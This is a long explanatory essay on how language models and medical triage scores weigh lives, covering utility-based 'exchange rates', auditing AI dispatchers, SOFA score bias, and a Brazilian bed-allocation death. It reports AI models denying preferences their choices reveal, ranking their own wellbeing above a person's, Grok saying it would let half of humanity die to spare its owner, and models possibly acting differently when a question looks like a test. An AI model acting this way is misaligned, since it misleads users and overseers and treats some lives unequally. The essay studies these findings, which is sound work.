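The exchange rate between lives is the number of lives from one group that a model's choices treat as equal to a given number from another group. The researchers find it by looking for the two numbers that give equal utility. In the example, *b* is 0.5 for both countries.

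- Saving ten people from A has a utility of 1.0 + 0.5 × ln 10 = 2.15.
- Saving *N* people from B has the same utility when 0.6 + 0.5 × ln *N* = 2.15.
- So ln *N* = 3.10, and *N* is about 22.

A seven-to-three preference between single lives, extended to larger groups with a curve, is enough to produce the figure, even if the model never compared ten people from A with 22 from B.

With this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices valued American lives much less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. The model traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model, when asked directly, may answer that it doesn't prefer one country's people to another's.

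Across 500 outcomes, the largest models contradicted themselves in under 1% of the sets of three that the researchers sampled, preferring one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Later models are also consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models, partly from choices about saving people of different religions and nationalities. The utilities correctly predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

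*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, used a similar method to compare how models value lives by race and sex. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast valued the groups roughly equally. The others valued white people or men much less than other groups. This suggests that the original result was not peculiar to GPT-4o, but any flaws in the method would affect both results.

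### Do the answers respond to the right things?

Economists who ask people what a cleaner river is worth have no correct answer to compare the replies with, so they check whether the replies change when something relevant changes and stay the same otherwise. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these checks to six language models. Each model advised an imaginary household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy that would cost the household between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax.

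Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller Anthropic model, voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 and the household earned $75,000. Its answers therefore can't be used to estimate a value for the river. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded sensibly to the tax, the household's income and the size of the improvement. But at an income of $75,000, they valued the policies at about four and six times what real households had, respectively. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing such tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

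For lives, the equivalent check is whether saving more people of the same group always has a higher utility, and how much higher. The size of that increase has a large effect on exchange rates. When two groups share the same *b*, one life of the first is worth *e* raised to the power (*a*₁ − *a*₂)/*b* lives of the second. In the table, *a*₁ − *a*₂ is always 0.4, as in the example above, and only *b* changes.

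| How fast utility rises with numbers (*b*) | Lives from B that equal ten from A |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 546 |

A small lean towards one group thus becomes an enormous exchange rate if the model's choices barely respond to numbers. A strong lean and near indifference to numbers are both faults, but the first endangers the group the model ranks low, while the second could lead the model to send help to the smaller of any two groups. Anyone who publishes an exchange rate should also publish *b*.

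If *b* differs between the groups, the rate depends on the number of people. Suppose country B has a *b* of 0.6 and everything else is as before. Ten people from A equal about 13 from B, which suggests a bias against B. But 1,000 people from A equal about 616 from B, which suggests a bias against A. Mazeika and colleagues dropped groups whose utilities fitted the curve badly, but a good fit doesn't rule out a reversal like this.

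Another difficulty is that the researchers asked which state of the world the model prefers, without saying that the people in the other option will die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news, and news that people in a country with poor hospitals have survived may imply more about the state of the world than the same news from a rich country. That would be a reasonable reading of the researchers' question, though a strange one if they had asked whom to rescue.

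### Order, wording and setting

Some models favour an option because of its position. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers what models would pay for different features from their choices. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, always took the first option, so its choices contained no information about trade-offs. GPT-4o showed little sign of this bias in that study, but Mazeika and colleagues found that it tended towards "A" when two outcomes were close, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended towards "B". They interpret this habit as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow it. Averaging the answers from both orders turns the habit into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better. This supports their interpretation, although a model that ignored the question would also produce an even split.

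They also translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside software logs. The utilities hardly changed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that none of these changes gives the model a different task. They gave five models the same choices with no context and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

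The broad order held across settings, with saving lives still ranked above receiving money, but the finer comparisons changed. For the typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one setting was 2.47 times the rate in another. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked stopping an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did not do this for any region in the news, Reddit and no-context settings.

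Trhlik and colleagues calculate their rates by dividing one utility by another, whereas Mazeika and colleagues solve for numbers of lives. A ratio of utilities can change drastically when one of them is close to zero, so the most extreme shifts probably mean little. The typical shift, a factor of 2.47, is harder to dismiss. A shift of that size could lower the invented rate of 22 people for ten to about nine for ten, which would reverse the bias.

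Other 2026 research found similar instability in less serious matters. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) had six models value flights, apartments and hotels one at a time, then say what price change would make two offers equal. The two sets of answers persistently disagreed. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate the value of objects, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, in sentences that also described a good or a wicked deed. One small model's ratings (Qwen2.5 7B) correlated much more strongly with the morality of the deed (0.73) than with the object's real price (0.24). Not every model did this, but it is a reason to check whether a sympathetic detail about the victims changes what a model would spend on rescuing them.

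Models may still have stable leanings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 models questions based on an international survey of human values, with 150,000 queries per model. Individual answers varied, but each model's answers clustered around its own centre. The survey covers general attitudes, not whom to rescue, so the result supports the idea of a stable leaning but doesn't measure its size. The evidence on how models weigh lives fits a leaning whose size depends heavily on the question.

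### What if the model can answer "equal"?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test of how forcing a model to choose affects its answers. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, using 11 countries from the original study. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

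Other models also often choose a neutral answer when one is available. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of answers were neutral. A test that doesn't allow neutral answers can therefore produce a ranking even when a model has no preference.

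Researchers have had the same dispute about human preferences. In the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors from around the world decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. Their roughly 40 million answers favoured humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, the young over the old and people of higher social status over those of lower status. The psychologists Bigman and Gray objected that the survey gave visitors no way to choose equal treatment. When they offered that option, people favoured it.

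Forced choices are useful because sometimes a car cannot avoid hitting someone. People may also say that everyone is equal because it is the respectable answer, and a developer may have trained its model to say so for the same reason. GPT-4o's neutral replies could therefore be a considered view or just politeness, while its forced replies could show a hidden bias or result from a question with no acceptable answer. More questions of the same kind won't settle this, since they all test what the model writes when asked about its preferences.

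"Equal treatment" can also be ambiguous. With one pedestrian on each side of the road, it means a coin toss. With one on the left and five on the right, it could mean counting every life the same, which saves the five, or giving both sides the same chance of survival. One person dies under the first rule, and three die on average under the second (½ × 1 + ½ × 5).

### What a hidden ranking does when the model acts

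Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects the quality of its work. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving people of a certain nationality. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was for. The entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged the model to try hard, the resulting entry won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect differences in quality.

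This is good evidence that the models didn't work harder to save the people they ranked highly. But a biased dispatcher can do harm just by choosing whom to send the boat to. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues that is closer to this case. It found mixed or no effects on how well models performed tasks, but the models' advice on donations did match their preferences. If that holds widely, donors could shift money between countries because of a bias that nobody chose.

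Suppose the river county uses a language model to sort emergency calls for its only rescue boat. A hundred times over the years, two equally urgent calls arrive together, one from each of two villages. An unbiased system would send the boat to each village first about 50 times. If the model favors one village seven to three, as in the example above, it sends the boat there first 70 times. Waiting for the second trip raises a caller's risk of death by two percentage points.

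- The second village waits 20 more times than it should, which costs it 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 expected deaths.
- The first village waits 20 fewer times, and has 0.4 fewer expected deaths.
- The county's total doesn't change.

When the two groups are the same size, an auditor who checked only total deaths would find nothing wrong. When the numbers differ, the model's preference can raise the total. If its choices really followed the exchange rate of 22 for ten, it would send the boat to ten people in the first village while 20 drowned in the second, and ten more people would die than necessary. The same preference would matter at least as much in a hospital that used a model to help rank its patients.

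Nobody in the second village would know to complain, but the county's staff would still be responsible for putting a system in charge of the boat without testing whether it treated callers alike.

### When the model states the number: Grok and Elon Musk's brain

In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a hypothetical question about sparing Musk's brain by saying it would accept the deaths of up to about half the world's population. When people tested it later, it refused to answer.

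This answer did not direct any real boat, so any material harm is hard to find. The case for an expressive harm is much stronger. A reader who knew that Musk owned the company could reasonably conclude that its product ranked its owner above billions of people, whether or not anyone at xAI intended that. The number had no support, not even a survey of what anyone would choose, and only records what the chatbot wrote that day.

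In Arctotherium's test, Grok 4 Fast was the only model that valued lives roughly equally by race and sex. A test of that kind doesn't measure how a model treats named individuals, and an auditor who checked this would have to think of including the developer's owner among the names tested.

The later refusals are weak evidence that xAI solved the problem, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. If a model gives an outrageous answer in 1% of conversations, someone who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.99²⁰). It takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even a model that always refused in conversation might favor some people over others when sorting calls.

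Publishing an exchange rate between lives from a laboratory test can also mislead readers. Americans who read that a chatbot values them at a tenth of a Japanese person may take this as a settled fact about the system, although the rate might be quite different if the model were writing a news article. But publication also lets other researchers find weaknesses in the test, as they did in this case. Researchers can reduce the harm by reporting the range of rates across settings and the result when the model could answer "equal".

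### How to audit a model

An office that plans to let a language model help choose between people can test it beforehand. The tests below start with the task the model will be given, because its answers to a questionnaire about values may not predict how it does that task.

1. Write test cases in the form that the model will meet at work. For the county, these are emergency calls and not questions about states of the world. Say plainly what happens to the people who wait. A model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test, so the cases should run through the real system.

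2. Make pairs of cases that are identical except for the group, and swap which comes first. With 400 such pairs, a model that treats the groups alike should favour each about half the time, give or take five percentage points. A result of 70% would be unmistakable.

3. Change the numbers. Twenty people in danger should get priority over ten in otherwise identical circumstances, whichever village they are from. If the model often fails this check, stop there, because an exchange rate calculated from its answers would be meaningless and it isn't fit to direct a boat anyway.

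4. Run the cases once with a forced choice and once with an option to call them equal. If the model calls them equal, look at what the system then does with the tie. Software that breaks ties by alphabetical order has its own ranking of villages.

5. Add details that should make no difference, such as a caller's job, spelling or good deeds, and include some named and famous people.

6. Once the system is in use, compare waiting times and deaths between groups. Keep a record of the model's version and repeat the tests after any update. Alexander and Kling could get the two newest models in their study only under undated names, so a later run might reach a different model without the tester knowing.

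The audit report should give the plain percentages first. A statement such as "The system chose the upstream village in 70% of matched calls" is easier to check than an exchange rate and less likely to mislead. The office can also see from it which fault to fix.

### Refusing, weighing equally or explaining

A developer also has to decide what its chatbot should write when someone asks whose life is worth more. The rules that companies publish for their models give only general help. Mahajan and colleagues describe 16 values that other researchers drew from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* and OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which set out how the companies' models should behave. The values include justice, respect, protection and truthfulness. Justice seems to favour counting everyone the same, but protection could favour a child over an adult, and truthfulness could favour admitting that the model's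 choices are unequal. Mahajan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that put models into conflicts between such values. It found contradictions and ambiguities in the rules, and it found that models with the same rules still behaved differently.

When someone asks a language model how many Belgians are worth one Dane, it can refuse without depriving them of anything valuable, and the developer avoids a headline. But refusing to state a ranking doesn't remove it, as GPT-4o's denials suggest. Refusal is also useless when a system has to decide who gets help. If the county's software declines to compare two calls, the boat goes to whoever called first, or to nobody.

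If every life has equal weight, Musk's life counts once, so it can't outweigh two others, let alone half of humanity. People also favoured this rule when Bigman and Gray offered it. When the groups differ in size, though, a developer has to say whether "equal" means counting each life or giving each side the same chance. The rule alone doesn't settle whether a patient's age or prospects may matter.

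An explanation suits those harder cases. A chatbot can set out why some people would save the five and others would toss a coin, and leave the decision to the person who has to make it. But some questions don't deserve a long explanation. Two pages of arguments for and against valuing one nationality above another would present the matter as open, and would probably anger readers, just as the hospital director angered people by agonising over the choice between a child and a million dollars.

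The best reply depends on the comparison. If someone asks a model to compare lives by nationality, race, religion or fame, it should answer briefly that the lives count equally. If someone asks it to compare one rescue with another, it should explain the choice. It should decline to make up a threshold, and if someone asks whether its own choices are biased, it should say that tests have found uneven results in models like it.

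Getting a model to act in line with its stated answer is harder. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its standing instructions, and this often made its choices match the ranking less well. A single instruction to treat lives equally might work better than a list of 16, since an earlier study they cite found that steering worked better with three values than with six. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to copy the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A language model played the citizens, using profiles from US census records, so the result shows that developers can change a model's preferences but doesn't show that the public would endorse the new ones. An office that adds "treat all callers equally" to its software's instructions should run the matched calls again before letting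 the software decide where to send the boat.

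## Scoring patients for scarce treatment

A patient at the bottom of a hospital's list for intensive care may never get a bed, whereas a caller who misses the county's rescue boat can usually hope for its second trip. Hospitals were ranking patients by triage scores long before they used AI. A nurse can work out many of these scores on paper, and some of the worst faults that researchers have found are in those paper scores.

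### What a score predicts

Whoever builds a triage score first chooses an outcome to predict, such as death in hospital. They then pick measurements that correlate with it, such as blood pressure, and a formula to combine them. The hospital decides where to set the cut-offs between priority groups, how to break ties, and who may override the result.

The choice of which outcome to predict can change who gets treated, even if every prediction is perfect. Suppose one intensive-care bed is free and three patients could use it.

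| Patient | Chance of dying without the bed | Chance of dying with the bed | Gain from the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Ben | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Carla | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

If the hospital treats the sickest first, the bed goes to Ana. If it picks the patient most likely to leave alive, the bed goes to Carla, who would probably have recovered on an ordinary ward. Ben has the most to gain, and a hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible should choose him. But hospitals seldom know a patient's chance of dying without a bed, because they don't withhold intensive care to find out. Their records mostly describe patients who got a bed, so patients like Carla are much easier to identify than patients like Ben.

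Emergency departments rank patients by urgency. Many American ones use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. Level 1 is for people who need immediate action to save their lives, and level 2 is for people at high risk, newly confused or in severe pain. Nurses sort everyone else mainly by how many kinds of test and treatment each person will probably need. Nearly all patients eventually see a doctor, so a mistake usually just delays care, although for a patient with a stroke the delay may decide the outcome.

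Rescuers at a train crash or an earthquake have less than a minute to assess each person. Under a common American method called START, anyone who can walk gets a green tag. The rescuer checks the others' breathing, their pulse and whether they can follow a simple command. A person who fails any of these checks gets a red tag and goes first, and a person who passes them all gets a yellow one. If someone still isn't breathing after the rescuer opens the airway, they get a black tag and the rescuer moves on. A disability can mistakenly raise a patient's priority. For example, a deaf man who doesn't hear a shouted command may get a red tag he doesn't need.

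Crisis plans, which US officials call crisis standards of care, apply when intensive care runs out. Many of them use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six body systems: lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain. A higher total means a sicker patient, who gets lower priority under these plans, whereas emergency departments treat sicker patients first. A family told only that "she scored eight" can't tell whether the score raises or lowers her priority.

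*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* describes one such plan at six Boston-area hospitals in the spring of 2020. Patients with a SOFA total under 6 got one priority point, those with a total of 6 to 9 got two, and the sickest got four. Serious long-term illness also counted. Redeployed nurses collected the figures from patients' records. Bands this wide leave many patients tied, so the plan needs a tiebreaker. A lottery gives tied patients an equal chance, while first come, first served favours people who live near the hospital or own a car. Some plans favour younger patients or health workers in a tie, and survival data cannot show that this is right.

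Bands can also make a small difference in score decide who has priority. In the Boston table, a patient with a SOFA total of 5 goes ahead of one with 6, even if the extra point came from a single blood test. A patient with 9 has the same priority as one with 6.

Ranking can still save lives. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* tested a French protocol on the records of 225 patients from the Covid-19 pandemic. The protocol sorts patients into four priority groups on admission and again at around day ten. If intensive care had stayed full and doctors had withheld it from the lowest group or withdrawn it, an estimated 32 of these patients who could have lived would have died. That would have freed 1,225 days of intensive care, enough to treat 92 other patients in the top two groups, of whom 60 would have survived, for a net gain of 28 lives. In a worse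 shortage, with care only for the top group, an estimated 92 other patients would have survived and 52 more would have died, a net gain of 40 lives.

These figures are estimates, and they assume that the 92 newcomers would almost certainly have died without intensive care. Under the protocol, 32 people in the lowest group would die who would have lived if their doctors had continued their treatment, and their families would know who they were.

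### The disability complaints of 2020

In March 2020, as American hospitals prepared to run short of ventilators, disability groups began filing complaints about state crisis plans with the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services. One complaint concerned Washington state's guidance that hospitals consider a patient's loss of physical ability and cognition when deciding whom to move out of intensive care. Another concerned a 2010 Alabama document that listed "profound mental retardation" and moderate to severe dementia among the reasons not to offer a ventilator. Tennessee's plan excluded some people with advanced neuromuscular disease. People who use a ventilator every day at home also feared that a hospital would take it and give it to someone else.

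The groups argued that plans like these treated a diagnosis as a reason to let someone die, regardless of whether that person would survive with treatment. The Office for Civil Rights largely agreed. In a bulletin issued on 28 March, it told hospitals not to ration care by stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgements of a person's relative "worth" based on disability or age.

Several states then changed their plans. Alabama withdrew the 2010 document in April. Pennsylvania dropped a list of conditions that automatically lowered a patient's priority. Tennessee removed its blanket exclusions in June, protected ventilators that patients bring with them, and told hospitals to adjust their scoring tools where a disability would distort the result. The states asked doctors to assess each patient individually instead of using the lists.

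Alabama's rule counts as real harm on nearly every step of the test. A reasonable reader would conclude that the state thought some people's lives less worth saving. The rule would also have led to more deaths. Suppose a woman with a profound intellectual disability and healthy lungs has a 70% chance of surviving pneumonia on a ventilator, and another patient has a 40% chance. Giving him the ventilator because the rule excludes her means 0.3 fewer expected survivors each time, for no medical reason. The state could also drop the rule without giving anything up.

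The fear that a hospital may take a patient's home ventilator can cause harm even when there is no shortage. Someone with this fear may stay at home when she is ill, and die there.

The scores themselves posed a subtler problem. SOFA measures the brain with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds marks for opening the eyes (up to 4), speaking (up to 5) and moving (up to 6). A fully alert man with cerebral palsy who has never been able to speak gets 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 out of 15, which SOFA converts into two points for brain failure. If he catches pneumonia and his lungs and kidneys add four points, his total is 6 instead of 4, and the Boston table puts him in a lower priority group because of a disability that has no bearing on his pneumonia. Nobody reading the plan would have seen an insult in it, so Tennessee's instruction to adjust the tools may have mattered as much as deleting the exclusions.

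The complaints were weaker where they objected to any prediction of survival. The Office for Civil Rights let states keep ranking patients by their chance of surviving in the near term, which some disabilities lower. A man whose muscle disease makes him unlikely ever to come off a ventilator may still lose his place after a careful individual assessment. Plans that also count the years a patient would live afterwards raise the same dispute as the quality-adjusted life year, and changing the formula can't settle it.

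States seldom put these plans formally into force, so nobody can say how many people the exclusions would have killed.

### When a score overstates one group's risk

Advocates found the exclusions by reading the plans, but the next fault became clear only when researchers compared predicted deaths with actual deaths.

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 95,549 intensive-care patients. Black patients died less often than white patients with the same SOFA score. The score therefore overstated Black patients' risk, which would have lowered their priority for treatment under a crisis plan. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* compared SOFA with two other severity scores. All three predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, and the error was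 largest for African American and Hispanic patients.

That second comparison also shows how a score can pass one test and fail another. A common measure of accuracy, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In one of the two databases, SOFA's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.79 for three of the four ethnic groups, so it ranked patients about equally well within each of those three, but it did considerably worse for Asian patients. A score can rank patients correctly within every group and still give one whole group scores that are too high. A hospital has to check calibration in each group separately to find this error.

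Two smaller studies of Covid-19 patients are consistent with this. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients at Yale New Haven's five hospitals had higher odds than white patients of a SOFA score of 6 or more, the first cut-off in the Boston table, but Hispanic patients did not. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in deaths or in admissions to intensive care. We would expect this pattern if the scores overstated Black patients' risk, though a study of one health system could easily miss a modest difference in deaths.

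To see how the error affects a queue, suppose two groups, A and B, each have 100 patients. In each group, 50 patients have a 20% chance of dying in intensive care and 50 have a 40% chance. Anyone who doesn't get a bed dies. The 80 available beds go to the patients with the lowest predicted risk, and a lottery breaks ties.

With an accurate score, the 100 lower-risk patients compete for 80 beds, and on average each group gets 40. If the score adds ten percentage points to everyone in group B, its lower-risk patients appear to have a 30% risk. All 50 of group A's lower-risk patients then get beds first, and group B gets the remaining 30. If the score adds 25 points, group B's lower-risk patients appear to have a 45% risk and rank behind even group A's higher-risk patients, whose risk is 40%.

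| Score | Beds for A | Beds for B | Survivors in A | Survivors in B | All survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40 | 40 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Adds 10 points to B | 50 | 30 | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Adds 25 points to B | 80 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 58 |

The smaller error moves ten beds from group B to group A, which causes eight more deaths in B and eight fewer in A. Total deaths don't change, so a hospital that tracked only the total would not notice. The larger error takes every bed from group B and causes six more deaths overall, because beds go to patients who are less likely to survive. The harm also depends on how scarce beds are. With 100 beds, the ten-point error would do no harm, since every lower-risk patient in both groups would get one.

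Both errors keep the patients in group B in the same order, so the group's AUROC would look just as good as group A's. Nobody in group B could tell from their own score that something was wrong.

Subtracting the excess for group B would write race into the formula, which many doctors and patients reject and which may be unlawful. A better repair is to find out what the score leaves out. SOFA, for example, gives points for high creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys. Black Americans have chronic kidney disease more often than white Americans, so some of them may get points for a condition they have had for years instead of for the illness that brought them in. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* notes that some researchers have proposed a modified SOFA.

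SOFA ignores age, so a man of 35 and a man of 80 with the same organ failure get the same score. Among 675 patients on ventilators with Covid-19 pneumonia, Raschke and colleagues (2021) found that SOFA predicted death with an AUROC of only 0.59, little better than chance, while age alone had 0.66. If Black patients in intensive care are younger on average than white ones, leaving out age would also overstate their risk.

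In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) examined adding age to these scores. They start from the view that current protocols use "biased and inaccurate" scores. Their patients were critically ill adults at 22 hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022, and nine in ten had Covid-19. They developed the scores at 12 hospitals and tested them at the other ten, which is the right approach because a formula tends to perform better on the patients used to develop it. Patients at a hospital outside the study may still differ from those in it. In the comparison of ethnic groups, patients with the same SOFA score died at notably different rates in the two databases.

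Including age in a score will remind people of the discount on older lives that the Bush administration proposed in 2002. A score can use age to predict who will survive the month, and hospital records can show whether that improves the forecast. It can also use age to favour patients with more years left, which places a higher value on saving them. A plan can include the first use without the second, and it should state which is meant, because an 80-year-old who loses a bed will see no difference.

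### Nurses and algorithms

People supply the inputs for both paper scores and software. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax and colleagues, 2023) compared the urgency level patients got on arrival with the care they turned out to need, across 5.3 million visits to Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California. Staff had rated about 3% of patients as less urgent than they were and 29% as more urgent. In relative terms, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to be underrated.

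An algorithm could narrow that gap, because it gives the same answer to the same inputs whoever the patient is. A program trained on nurses' past ratings will learn their habits, but one trained on what later happened to patients may correct them. Even then, a nurse still enters the main complaint and the pain level, and a nurse who doubts a patient's pain will enter a lower figure. A program could also remove the gap by making more mistakes. If nurses underrate 3% of white patients and 3.6% of Black patients, a program that underrates 13% of both treats the two groups equally but is much more dangerous.

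That 13% is a real result. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested two triage tools built on language models, one that worked from a prompt alone and one with added rules, on 10,030 emergency cases. The tool without the rules matched the recorded ESI level 57.5% of the time and rated 13.1% of patients too low. The tool with the rules matched 42.8% and rated 29.8% too low. (These rates are not comparable with the Kaiser figure, which measures ratings against the care patients needed.)

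The mistakes were worst for patients at level 1, who need immediate action. The tool without rules put 67.1% of them at a less urgent level, and the tool with rules put 85.1%. When the tool without rules made this error, it was nearly always off by a single level, but the tool with rules put 45.1% of level 1 patients at level 3 or a less urgent level. Both tools also underrated urgency more often for acute neurological complaints than for complaints in general.

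When Heerschap and colleagues ran each of 40 cases 20 times, the tool with added rules always gave the same ESI level for a given case, while the other gave its most common answer 85% of the time. The tool with added rules also wrote shorter text that scored as easier to read. But it was wrong more often, and two critical-care doctors who read the outputs rated it lower. Someone choosing between the tools might easily have picked it anyway, and patients and administrators may well mistake consistency for fairness.

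### A death in Minas Gerais

On 19 May 2026 the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais began using a new platform, Core-MG, to assign beds in its public hospitals. On 2 June Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, who was 32, went into hospital with what doctors thought were gallstones. She got worse in a hospital in the small town of São João Nepomuceno and needed intensive care. Her family say she waited five days for a transfer and that they went to court to speed it up. She was moved to a town 300 kilometres away and died within hours of arriving.

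Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* relays the family's account from the Brazilian news outlet MG1. Molina's twin sister, the lawyer Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, said that the platform gave Molina 6.8 when her condition deserved a 10, and that she "wasn't just a number or a protocol within the system". The recorded cause of death is septic shock, but the family said doctors were still investigating other conditions, including botulism.

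The state health department told MG1 that Core-MG had not fundamentally changed the criteria for finding beds, that staff had registered Molina immediately, and that the choice of bed depends on clinical needs as well as distance. The state government's news agency defended the platform more fully on 19 June, without mentioning her, in *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*. Hospitals fill in compulsory fields, the system produces priority indicators and a first classification, and doctors known as regulators then reassess every request.

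Furtado had complained that doctors could no longer decide for themselves whether a patient is gravely ill. Both accounts could be true. The newspaper Folha da Manhã reported in August that Core-MG had moved decisions about beds to a central office in Belo Horizonte, the state capital. A doctor there may review each score while the bedside doctor has no say in it.

It is unclear whether the score of 6.8 came from a trained AI model or a table of points. In October 2025 the state announced in Agência Minas' *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS* that a planned bed platform would use AI. But when Core-MG opened, Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos* described compulsory fields, care protocols and priority indicators, and did not call the score AI. The difference is small for the family, but an investigator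 would need to know which it was, because a table of points can be checked by hand.

The state also reported that deaths had fallen by 36% from the same period a year earlier, under the old system, even though daily requests had risen from about 2,500 to 4,500. If that is right and the platform caused it, withdrawing Core-MG would kill far more people than it would save. But Agência Minas did not specify which deaths the state had counted, and a milder season for infections or a change in record-keeping could also lower the figure. At a hearing in the state assembly on 1 July, prosecutors complained that they could not see some of the platform's indicators (*Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas*, 2026). These included the number of patients who had died while waiting for a bed, which is the figure the public most needs to judge the state's claim.

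Other people at the hearing described problems unrelated to scoring. Prosecutor Josely Ramos Pontes said the platform held inconsistent information about which hospitals could perform which procedures, so it might send patients to places that couldn't treat them. Airton Carlos da Silva, a doctor who regulates admissions in Belo Horizonte, said this had already happened, and that regulators had no part in designing the tool and received too little training. The State Health Council had asked for a gradual start in regions with less demand. Poliana Lopes, the deputy health secretary, promised to look into the prosecutors' reports. She conceded that staff without a doctor's training had at times done work related to regulation, but said the department does not operate this way now.

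The city of Juiz de Fora had already gone to court over the platform, Zanella (2026) reported on 10 June in *PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação*. The report also covered another patient, a mother of twins who died during a search for a neurological intensive-care bed. By late August, four town governments told Folha da Manhã that communication with the central office had improved but seriously ill patients still faced long waits.

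None of this establishes that Molina died because of her 6.8 score. To find out, an investigator would need to know what the hospital entered and when, whether a regulator reviewed the score as her test results worsened, and which suitable beds were free on each of the five days. If none were free, a score of 10 would not have helped her. If beds went to patients who were less ill, the family's complaint is about a death, and the remark about "just a number" matters much less. The state could answer most of these questions from its own records, since it advertises that the platform makes requests traceable.

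### What a hospital has to decide

A hospital first has to decide what to predict. One that can treat everyone eventually should predict how much harm waiting will do. One that has run out of beds should predict as closely as it can how much each patient would gain from one, and should check the predictions against deaths in each group it serves. If it can only predict survival with treatment, it should first limit the list to patients who can't do without a bed, which excludes Carla.

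The hospital also has to decide who sees the score. The treating doctor needs the score and the measurements behind it, because the doctor is most likely to notice that a speech impairment has been scored as brain failure or that the score relies on yesterday's blood test. Patients and relatives should be able to see both too, because they may spot errors that staff miss. If the hospital keeps the score secret, they will still hear about it, probably from someone who can't explain it.

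Hospitals need separate procedures for correcting a wrong input and for hearing complaints about the rule itself. Someone on duty all night should be able to correct an input within minutes. The hospital should publish the rule and hear objections to it, such as to the use of age to break ties, before an emergency. Otherwise the people who succeed in changing a ranking will be those with a lawyer in the family, though having one didn't save Molina.

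Doctors should be able to override the score, because no formula includes everything. They should record the reason each time. Unrecorded overrides can bring back the unequal treatment that the score was supposed to remove, and nobody could measure it. If doctors never override the score, they may have stopped reading the cases. The hospital also needs to rescore patients at fixed times, because a patient's score can change a lot in two days.

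When a patient is refused an intensive-care bed, a doctor should tell the family in person and begin with the shortage. The doctor might say, "We have no intensive-care bed free tonight. Two other patients are more likely to survive with one. We are still treating your sister here, and we will look at this again at six in the morning." The family may be furious, but they will know why it happened, who decided, and when the decision might change. Telling them "Her score was too low" leaves out the shortage and makes the refusal sound like a judgment of her. The doctor should also ask the family whether anything in the record looks wrong.

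### What the law requires

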